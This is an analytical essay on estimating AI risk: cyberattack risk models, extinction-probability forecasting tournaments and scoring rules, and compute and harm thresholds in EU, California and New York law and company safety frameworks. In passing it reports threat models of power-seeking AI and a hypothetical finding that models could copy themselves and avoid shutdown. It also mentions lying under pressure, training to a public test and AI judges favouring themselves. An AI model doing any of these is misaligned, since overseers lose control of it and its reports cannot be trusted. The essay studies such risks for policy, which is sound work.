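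Dependence between factors becomes harder to handle as risk models grow. Five factors form ten pairs, any of which might be correlated, and ten factors form 45. Most current risk models assume the factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. Estimating the correlations might not help, because each estimate is itself uncertain, and together they could add more uncertainty than they remove. This is a reason to prefer small risk models, even though detailed ones look more realistic.

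Most risk models also describe a single point in time. Defenders and attackers change their methods within a single attack and from month to month, and the ability of AI changes too. SaferAI's "state of the art" was the AI of October 2025, half a year before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because the estimates are tied to benchmark tasks, analysts can get estimates for a more capable AI without asking the experts again, but these won't account for changes in defences since the experts were asked. Workshop participants generally wanted updates whenever important evidence appears, such as a new kind of attack, not only on fixed dates. They doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

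The hardest part is checking the estimate. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that people most want to estimate haven't happened, and the estimates are meant to help prevent them. Analysts can vary each input to see how much the total changes, but this shows only where an error would matter most.

They can, however, check parts of a risk model. The biology trial, for example, measured something close to one of the probabilities, a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work with AI. For those participants and AI models, using the planners' forecast for that step would have made the risk model's total almost eight times too high. A trial like this can replace one guess with a measurement, but it can't validate the whole calculation.

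Researchers can also check risk models against ordinary crime. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice, so it would count against the model if no rise appeared. If attacks did increase, the cause would be harder to identify, because AI and criminal methods are both changing quickly. As AI becomes a normal part of hacking, researchers will also lose the ability to compare attacks carried out with and without it.

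### The case for calculating anyway

Defenders of risk models, who don't claim that the totals are accurate, argue partly that building a model forces people to state their assumptions. A prediction that AI will increase the damage from cybercrime tenfold is easier to prove wrong than a prediction of a "significant" increase, which could be said to fit almost any outcome. And if one expert's total is twice another's, the two can compare their estimates for each factor. They may find that they disagree only about how often criminals get past the first login page, which they could then investigate.

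Much of this benefit comes from drawing the steps and writing down the evidence for each, which people can do without calculating or publishing a total. A published total may do harm if officials repeat it without the assumptions.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models of the same danger, as weather forecasters do, and paying more attention to whether the models support the same decision than to whether they give the same total risk. To apply this to the invented attack, suppose faster security updates would halve attackers' chance of success at the first step, stricter login rules would halve it at the second, and better backups would cut the damage from each successful attack by 30%.

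| Safeguards | Damage if steps are independent | Damage if steps are perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | $200 million |
| Updates | $12.5 million | $100 million |
| Backups | $17.5 million | $140 million |
| Updates and login rules | $6.3 million | $100 million |
| Updates and backups | $8.8 million | $70 million |

The two risk models' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of eight, but both rank updates above backups. A company that can afford only one safeguard can choose updates without knowing whether the steps are independent. If it can afford two, it needs to know, because the answer determines what to add to the updates. If the steps are independent, the login rules are the best addition. If they are perfectly correlated, backups are better, because any group skilled enough to get past the updates will also get past the login rules. Agreement between risk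 models is therefore useful, but analysts have to check for it in each decision. It is also weak evidence if all the models share a mistake, such as leaving out the same scenario.

To decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release, a regulator needs to know the level of risk, so agreement about safeguards isn't enough. Risks of $25 million and $200 million could fall on opposite sides of a limit. Jackson and colleagues accept that different uses need different standards of evidence. A rough estimate or a lower bound may be enough to decide which defence to improve first, but enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound, which current methods are poorly suited to provide.

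The remaining argument is that people who refuse to calculate still rely on estimates. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and would stop the invented attacks completely. If a company that would bear all the damage declines to buy it because of the price, it is acting as if the expected damage were below $30 million a year, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. That assumption is correct if each step succeeds half the time and wrong if the rate is 60%.

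This is a good reply to anyone who would replace an uncertain calculation with an unexplained hunch, but it doesn't prove that the calculation will be more accurate. An experienced security chief may estimate the total well without knowing how to divide it into steps, and Murray and colleagues themselves warn that splitting a problem too finely can lose what experts know implicitly. A company could ask for the chief's overall estimate first and then for the product of the separate steps. If one were $25 million and the other $200 million, the company would have reason to re-examine both before deciding on the safeguard.

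## Putting a probability on human extinction

Many people have published a subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction, often called their "p(doom)". Unlike estimates of next year's losses from cyberattacks, these estimates have no past cases to draw on. A government that accepted an estimate of, say, 10% within a few decades would have to treat AI as one of its most urgent problems.

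Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not rely on such numbers. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to people who reasonably doubt it.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, with a reliable theory, or with a record of accurate forecasts.
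3. For extinction caused by AI, no forecaster has any of these.
4. Governments should therefore not restrict AI development on the strength of such probabilities.

They accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't object to extinction forecasts as research or to companies using them. They object to using the forecasts to justify burdensome, coercive policies, such as restricting the open release of AI models. People who would lose by such a rule can fairly ask for reasons, which a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't give them.

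### Past cases and theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the risk depends mostly on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it, and that none of these cases provides evidence about that.

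A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed a huge asteroid hitting the Earth, but they can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is shaky, and the estimate has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

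Forecasters can also divide the risk into steps, as analysts do for cyberattacks. Hadshar's post on AI forecasts lists an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, each of which was still a judgement. The result was a chance of about 14% that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and do enormous damage.

### What the forecasters said

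From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions.

Participants first answered privately, then discussed the questions in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. The institute paid cash prizes to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful. For near-term questions, it set money aside to reward accuracy once the answers were known. It couldn't do that for questions about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

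One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. The final answers of 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters were as follows:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts disagreed with one another as well as with the superforecasters. A quarter of them gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

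Four months of argument made little difference. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says the experts' median started at 6% and the superforecasters' at 0.5%. The gap therefore shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' final median was still eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people who are unlikely to be proved wrong soon look for evidence that confirms their beliefs.

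Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the two groups agreed fairly well where they had past data, such as on global warming. They diverged on things that have never happened, such as an engineered pandemic. This is what one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Alexander also quotes a participant who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, so the label "AI expert" may overstate their knowledge.

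The people who took part may also have been unusually worried about AI. About 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the tournament report that a reader quotes under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Many people in that movement consider AI a grave danger. But Karger points out that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the problem to spend 50 hours forecasting it. Three superforecasters told him they were staying out because they didn't think the risks were serious, so he suspects that those who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general.

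The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the two groups in the tournament. It then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events and asked again. Their median fell to one in 30 million. With a world population of about 8 billion, these are the expected deaths each answer implies:

| Forecast | Probability | Expected deaths |
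|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 240 million |
| Public, first answer | 2% | 160 million |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 30 million |
| Public, after seeing rare events | 1 in 30 million | About 270 |

Asking the public in a different way changed their estimate 600,000-fold, which dwarfs the difference between experts and superforecasters. In a later version without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability offered, which suggests that they meant "very unlikely" rather than a particular number. When Karger described the experiment, nobody had tried it on experts or superforecasters. The effect on them would probably be smaller because they are more used to thinking about probabilities, but even a small fraction of a 600,000-fold change would be large.

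### Can a track record help?

People usually judge forecasters by scoring rules. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The same forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

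Neither rule imposes much of a penalty for exaggerating a tiny risk:

| Forecast | Log score, no event | Log score, event | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | −0.000001 | −13.8 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

If human extinction doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance loses a hundredth of a point on the log score. One slightly better forecast about an election could offset that loss.

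Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect that a forecaster overestimates small probabilities. Forecasters F and G predict events whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and on the order of a trillion for the better Brier score.

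G makes mistakes only on the 1% of events with a probability below 1%, and each mistake worsens its score only slightly. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage per question is about ε²/4 on the log score, or 0.000025 points, and ε³/3 on the Brier score, or 0.0000003. Luck moves a single score by far more than that, so detecting F's advantage takes an enormous number of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate the number as 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, leaving out the constants. With the constants, the numbers are about two billion and two trillion questions.

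But these figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so most of the forecasts are needed to average out the luck of who got the easier set. In a tournament, both can answer the same ones. Their scores are then identical on every event with a true probability of 1% or more, and only the rare events separate them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't calculate this case, but their other assumptions are enough to do it. On the log score, the variance of the difference between F and G is about ε²/4 per question, the same as F's average advantage. A 95% chance of success requires that advantage to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so the number of questions is

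*N* ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

The same method gives about 81,000 questions for the Brier score. Both numbers are somewhat low, because the result depends on only about half a dozen rare events happening, and chance variation in so few events is skewed. Allowing for that raises them to roughly 140,000 and 100,000. A hundred thousand questions is a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's lower figure, but it is still far more than the 172 in the whole tournament, and far more than anyone will answer.

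A tester could save effort by asking only about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real probability is one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that none happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Three hundred non-events would be decent evidence that her estimates are too high, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable". But a tester would need about 300,000 non-events to show that an estimate of one in 100,000 was too high.

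A more basic difficulty is that the test events have to resemble AI extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun testing how well people estimate rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, but someone could do well on those and still be bad at estimating AI risk. Waiting won't help much either. If humanity survives to 2100, the median probability assigned to that outcome will have been 99.62% among superforecasters and 97% among experts, so the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

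Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, are available sooner. The five experts with the best scores had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for experts as a whole, and the best superforecasters were also less worried than other superforecasters. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring by being better at predicting one another, and they are a small community who talk to each other a lot. Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a paper by its organisers, warned that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to producing actionable forecasts of existential risk.

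### Accuracy on nearer questions

Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups did badly on AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

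The experts' success on the four AI questions is limited evidence that they are also right about extinction. All four questions concern how well models handle exams and similar tests, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four. Over all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, although combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

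The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the near-term questions with their views about long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. The participants' results so far are therefore almost no help in judging whether 3% or 0.38% is nearer the truth.

Underestimating the speed of AI progress is a different mistake from underestimating what powerful AI would do. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. So a superforecaster who now expects powerful AI sooner has reason to raise their estimate, but would probably still be much less worried than the experts. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after such AI exists, and nobody has resolved any questions about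 that.

### Vague words and changing numbers

Defenders of extinction forecasts, like defenders of risk models, reply that people who refuse to give numbers are still making estimates. An official who calls the risk "negligible" has made a vague one. If one person calls extinction "unlikely" and means 10%, and another says the same and means one in a million, they might not notice for years that they disagree.

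Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people misunderstand numbers as well. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of doom at about 15%, roughly 40 times the superforecasters' median. They say such numbers give experts' vague fears a false precision, and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. But the example also supports using numbers, because without the 15% figure listeners would not have known how much danger Khan's optimism allowed for.

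A second defence is that changes in a forecast are informative even if its level is doubtful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion came on 24 February. Newspapers were publishing confident articles both for and against the likelihood of an invasion, and readers could use the changing forecast to weigh them.

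Forecasters, however, have no evidence about AI extinction as clear as troop movements are about an invasion. In the year after summer 2022, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and Metaculus's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few tournament participants in May 2023, after the same releases, most kept their earlier forecasts. If one group more than doubles its estimate and another hardly changes its own, the change may reflect the groups more than the danger. This is less of a problem for forecasts of AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept as useful to policymakers when the outcomes are well defined.

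### Uncertainty cuts both ways

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, nobody can show that it is low. The reader asked how the pair could then be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe).

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the danger, but they consider the question outside their argument. They place the burden of proof on the people who are using high estimates to justify policies that limit freedom. A low estimate would deserve the same scrutiny if somebody used it to justify a restrictive policy.

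This is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to produce the evidence, and its consequences for policy are a separate matter. But it doesn't establish anything about the size of the risk or support their claim that restrictions would make matters worse. They could still be right, since people can know that something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but they would need to give reasons, which they put off to a later essay.

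Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that work for a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader might add that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. This would rule out modest, inexpensive measures that meet the first condition but are nearly useless against a serious danger.

### Probability and confidence

Both sides sometimes confuse a probability with the confidence behind it. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) uses "confidence" to mean the extent to which analysts believe they have a sound basis for an estimate. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance may have excellent polls that show an even race, or may know nothing about the election. The paper divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate would change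 with new information.

Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a decision by President George W. Bush. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden told him that a site in Syria was certainly part of a nuclear weapons programme, but that he could say so only with low confidence because analysts hadn't found the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. In standard decision theory, a well-supported 90% and a poorly supported 90% justify the same action. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that many people nevertheless think a state needs concrete evidence before it harms anyone, which is why a jury shouldn't convict on a strong hunch.

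This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise, and they cite the paper themselves. They say AI extinction forecasts do badly on both the reliability of the evidence and the range of opinion. But a rule that companies must report accidents does far less harm than an air strike or a prison sentence, and it would be odd to demand the same standard of evidence for all three.

Widely differing estimates can still be combined into a single number. In 2011, advisers gave President Obama estimates from 30% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, and Obama complained that this only confused matters. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) recommends averaging the estimates, weighted by how plausible each one is, so a decision maker who finds 40% and 80% equally plausible should act as if the probability were 60%.

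Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction forecasts are inflated, partly because they suspect that scoring rules push forecasts above what people really believe. Suppose a forecaster finds 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% equally plausible. The middle value is 0.01%, but the average is 0.34%, and scoring rules reward her for reporting the average. That average is the right figure for calculating expected deaths, so reporting it isn't a mistake, which weakens their argument. But nearly all of it comes from the 1%, so she has no good reason for 0.34% unless she has one for treating 1% as plausible.

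Friedman and Zeckhauser think confidence is most useful to decision makers when it shows how far an estimate might move, because they can then choose between acting now and waiting for more information. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for evidence that would change people's views of AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views of the risk.

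A separate follow-up brought together 22 people, some deeply worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each and, in Karger's judgement, came to understand each other's arguments well, but they hardly changed their estimates. The groups were closer on the next thousand years, over which the worried group saw a 40% chance of AI causing extinction or another disaster on a huge scale, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Much of the 250-fold difference was therefore about timing, which a single probability for 2100 doesn't show.

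The participants also said how they would change their forecasts if various things happened by 2030. For example, the sceptics would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding. Learning the answer to even the most informative question would, on average, close only about one point of the 25-point gap between the two groups. By the participants' own estimates, a government that waited until 2030 for the groups to agree would probably find that they still disagreed.

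## Numerical thresholds in law and company policy

Governments can regulate AI without first agreeing on how dangerous it is, by writing rules that apply to every model that exceeds a numerical threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule under which officials compare a measured quantity with a fixed value and scrutinize companies above that value more than those below it.

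A speed limit illustrates the benefits of putting a number in a rule. Drivers know in advance how fast they may go, police can hold everyone to the same standard, and a court can convict on a camera's reading. If the law only required a sensible speed, a court could consider the weather, but two people who drove identically might get different verdicts. The drawback of a fixed limit is that some driving above it is harmless and some driving below it is dangerous.

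Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish AI thresholds by what they measure. In this table, the first example comes from European law and the other two are invented:

| Threshold | What it measures | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations needed to train a model | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Capability | What a model can do | Can guide a novice through making a known virus |
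| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Adds more than one in a million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people |

Koessler and colleagues would use compute, which is the easiest to measure but the weakest evidence of harm, to select models for closer examination. They would use capability to trigger safeguards. Risk is what people care about but is the hardest to measure, and they would give risk estimates a larger role if the estimates become more reliable.

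### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, for example 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. Chips rarely run at full speed, so a developer would need more of them. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, but nobody can test what a model can do until it exists.

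Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The company must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the size of the model's training data and how many businesses use it.

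President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, uses the same threshold. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, also set a threshold of $100 million in training costs.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that no government has explained why the limit should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Her main argument is that compute is becoming a weaker proxy for what a model can do, because better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. "Scaling laws" predict how much better a model gets at continuing a text as its training grows, but they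 often fail to predict which skills it will have.

The Falcon example is weaker than it looks, because the legal thresholds count operations, not parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Llama therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. The example still supports Hooker, because Llama did better with less compute.

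Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when it answers a question. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, got better at hacking when testers let it use more tokens, but its training compute would not reflect that improvement. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on this later computing. It also lists ways to build a leading model and stay under a training threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

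### The defence of a crude filter

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy and defend it only as an initial filter. They think Hooker gives too little weight to this limited role. A company that cuts its compute to avoid the rules will usually end up with a weaker model. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies the paperwork.

How accurate a threshold must be depends on the consequences for models above it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a crude threshold does little harm if it only requires a company to register its model with the government. A rule that prevented a company from releasing the model would need more careful cost-benefit analysis. The EU's duties fall in between. Notifying the Commission is easy, but evaluating a model for systemic risks takes considerable work, and what the company must do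 about the risks depends partly on what it finds.

The filter defence works better when a harmless model is above the threshold, because later tests can clear it, than when a dangerous model is below the threshold, because nobody has to run those tests. The Commission could correct the second kind of mistake by using its power to designate smaller models, but it would first have to notice the model.

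Another argument for compute is that outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler point out that the companies that rent out chips could confirm a developer's figures without learning its trade secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that, in practice, regulators rely on figures the developers report themselves and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

People also disagree about which compute to count. A recital of the AI Act includes the compute for later improvements such as fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later training is hard to track and usually adds about 1% (14% in the largest case they knew of for a language model). If a company used 9 × 10²⁴ operations in the main run and 14% more afterwards, its model would exceed the European threshold by the recital's count but not by Heim and Koessler's. Their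 argument has weakened since 2024, because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning after the main run.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some favour well-designed thresholds, some oppose them, and others would accept them only alongside closer proxies for risk. It gives usage statistics as an example of a measure that could track risk well but may be hard to collect.

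### Keeping the number up to date

When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling roughly every six months, so a fixed threshold would catch more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶.

It isn't obvious whether regulators should respond by raising or lowering the threshold. If the compute needed for an ability halves every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later, so a regulator worried about that ability should lower the threshold. But the same progress brings smaller companies above the old threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Regulators might also raise it if models just above it turned out to be harmless.

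Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts itself, as the EU's poverty line does by following median income. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5% to 10%. They would always have models to examine, but a company could not be sure before training whether its model would be among them. The number examined would also depend on how many weak models companies released. With a 5% cut-off, regulators would examine ten models out of 200, but 20 if companies released another 200 weak ones. A percentile also measures relative danger, so regulators would examine the same share of models whether that year's models were all safe or all dangerous.

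The AI Act instead requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, while criteria for systemic risk had dropped down the list. By April, experts and EU governments were urging an update, but the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The Act's first substantive amendment, which took effect on 27 July, delayed many rules for high-risk AI systems but left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The consolidated text of that date still sets the compute threshold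 at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Article 51 also lets officials classify a model by its capabilities, using "indicators and benchmarks", but it doesn't name a benchmark or a passing score. Recital 111 requires these tools to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (Reuel, 2025) cites Article 51 as a reason to worry about the poor quality of many benchmarks.

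Leaving the benchmark out of the Act was probably wise. If legislators had named SWE-bench Verified in 2024, the law would now depend on a test that OpenAI has since abandoned. But with no benchmark named, a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will cross a benchmark threshold, as it can with the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

### Deaths, dollars and "state of the art"

California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for harm as well as compute. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

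The numbers in this definition concern only severity. A risk threshold also needs a probability, but for that the law has only the word "material". A company might estimate that its model adds one in a million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people, or one in a thousand. The definition doesn't determine which of these is material. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 for each year a plant runs, and broadly acceptable below one in a million, according to Koessler and colleagues.

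The severity thresholds also apply to each incident separately, so they can miss harm spread across many incidents. If criminals used a model in 100 separate attacks that each killed 40 people, 4,000 people would die without any one incident reaching the threshold for deaths. Any cut-off excludes some serious cases, but this exclusion reflects a decision to focus on single disasters rather than accumulated harm.

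SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't ban models that pose such risks. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Much of what the state can enforce therefore depends on how precisely the company worded its framework.

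New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, broadly follows California's approach. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Officials can easily check whether a report met that deadline, though they may have to argue with the company about what counts as an incident and when it learned of one.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to model and estimate systemic risk using "state of the art" methods, but the Code doesn't define these, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. Because risk estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, two companies could follow the Code in good faith and get very different results for the same danger. The vague wording does let the duty change as methods improve. If legislators had fixed a method in 2025, companies might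 have had to keep using it after researchers found a better one.

Adding a number to a vague rule helps only if people can measure the quantity accurately enough. For example, a company might promise stronger safeguards once a model gives novices "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon. It could then define meaningful uplift as a doubling of novices' chance of success. But the result of the 2025 laboratory trial was consistent with both a doubling and no benefit at all, so a result like that would not show whether a model had reached the threshold.

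### How companies set their own limits

Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

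All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. For important steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider". Several judged the risk from their own models relative to competitors' models, so all the companies could lower their standards together without breaking their promises.

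The 18% is itself a composite index, which depends on a choice of weights and on scores that Stelling and colleagues say involve subjective judgement. It measures whether a document contains certain commitments, not whether they are good or whether the company keeps them. Most of the team works at SaferAI, which develops quantitative risk models and so has an interest in numerical limits. The finding about vague wording is easier to check than the totals because anyone can read the frameworks.

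Some companies set numerical limits. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed a model to be released only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a public benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can run the same test to check whether the company kept its promise. The limit is precise but not strict, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. MASK is also only a proxy for the danger that people will lose control of an AI system, and because it is public, developers could train their models for the test.

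Anthropic has a test much closer to the danger it is worried about, that AI will speed up its own development faster than people can manage. The test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. To apply it, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Suppose progress has doubled while a company also hired researchers and bought chips. If the new staff and chips alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast, and the effects multiply, AI is responsible for a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.3, which is well below the threshold. If they alone would have made it only 1.1 times as fast, AI's factor is about 1.8, which is nearly a doubling. Someone must also decide how long a speed-up has to last to count as sustained.

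In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, and AI judges tend to favour themselves. If that bias were constant, it would affect the trend less than the level, so the rise is probably better evidence than the 26% figure.

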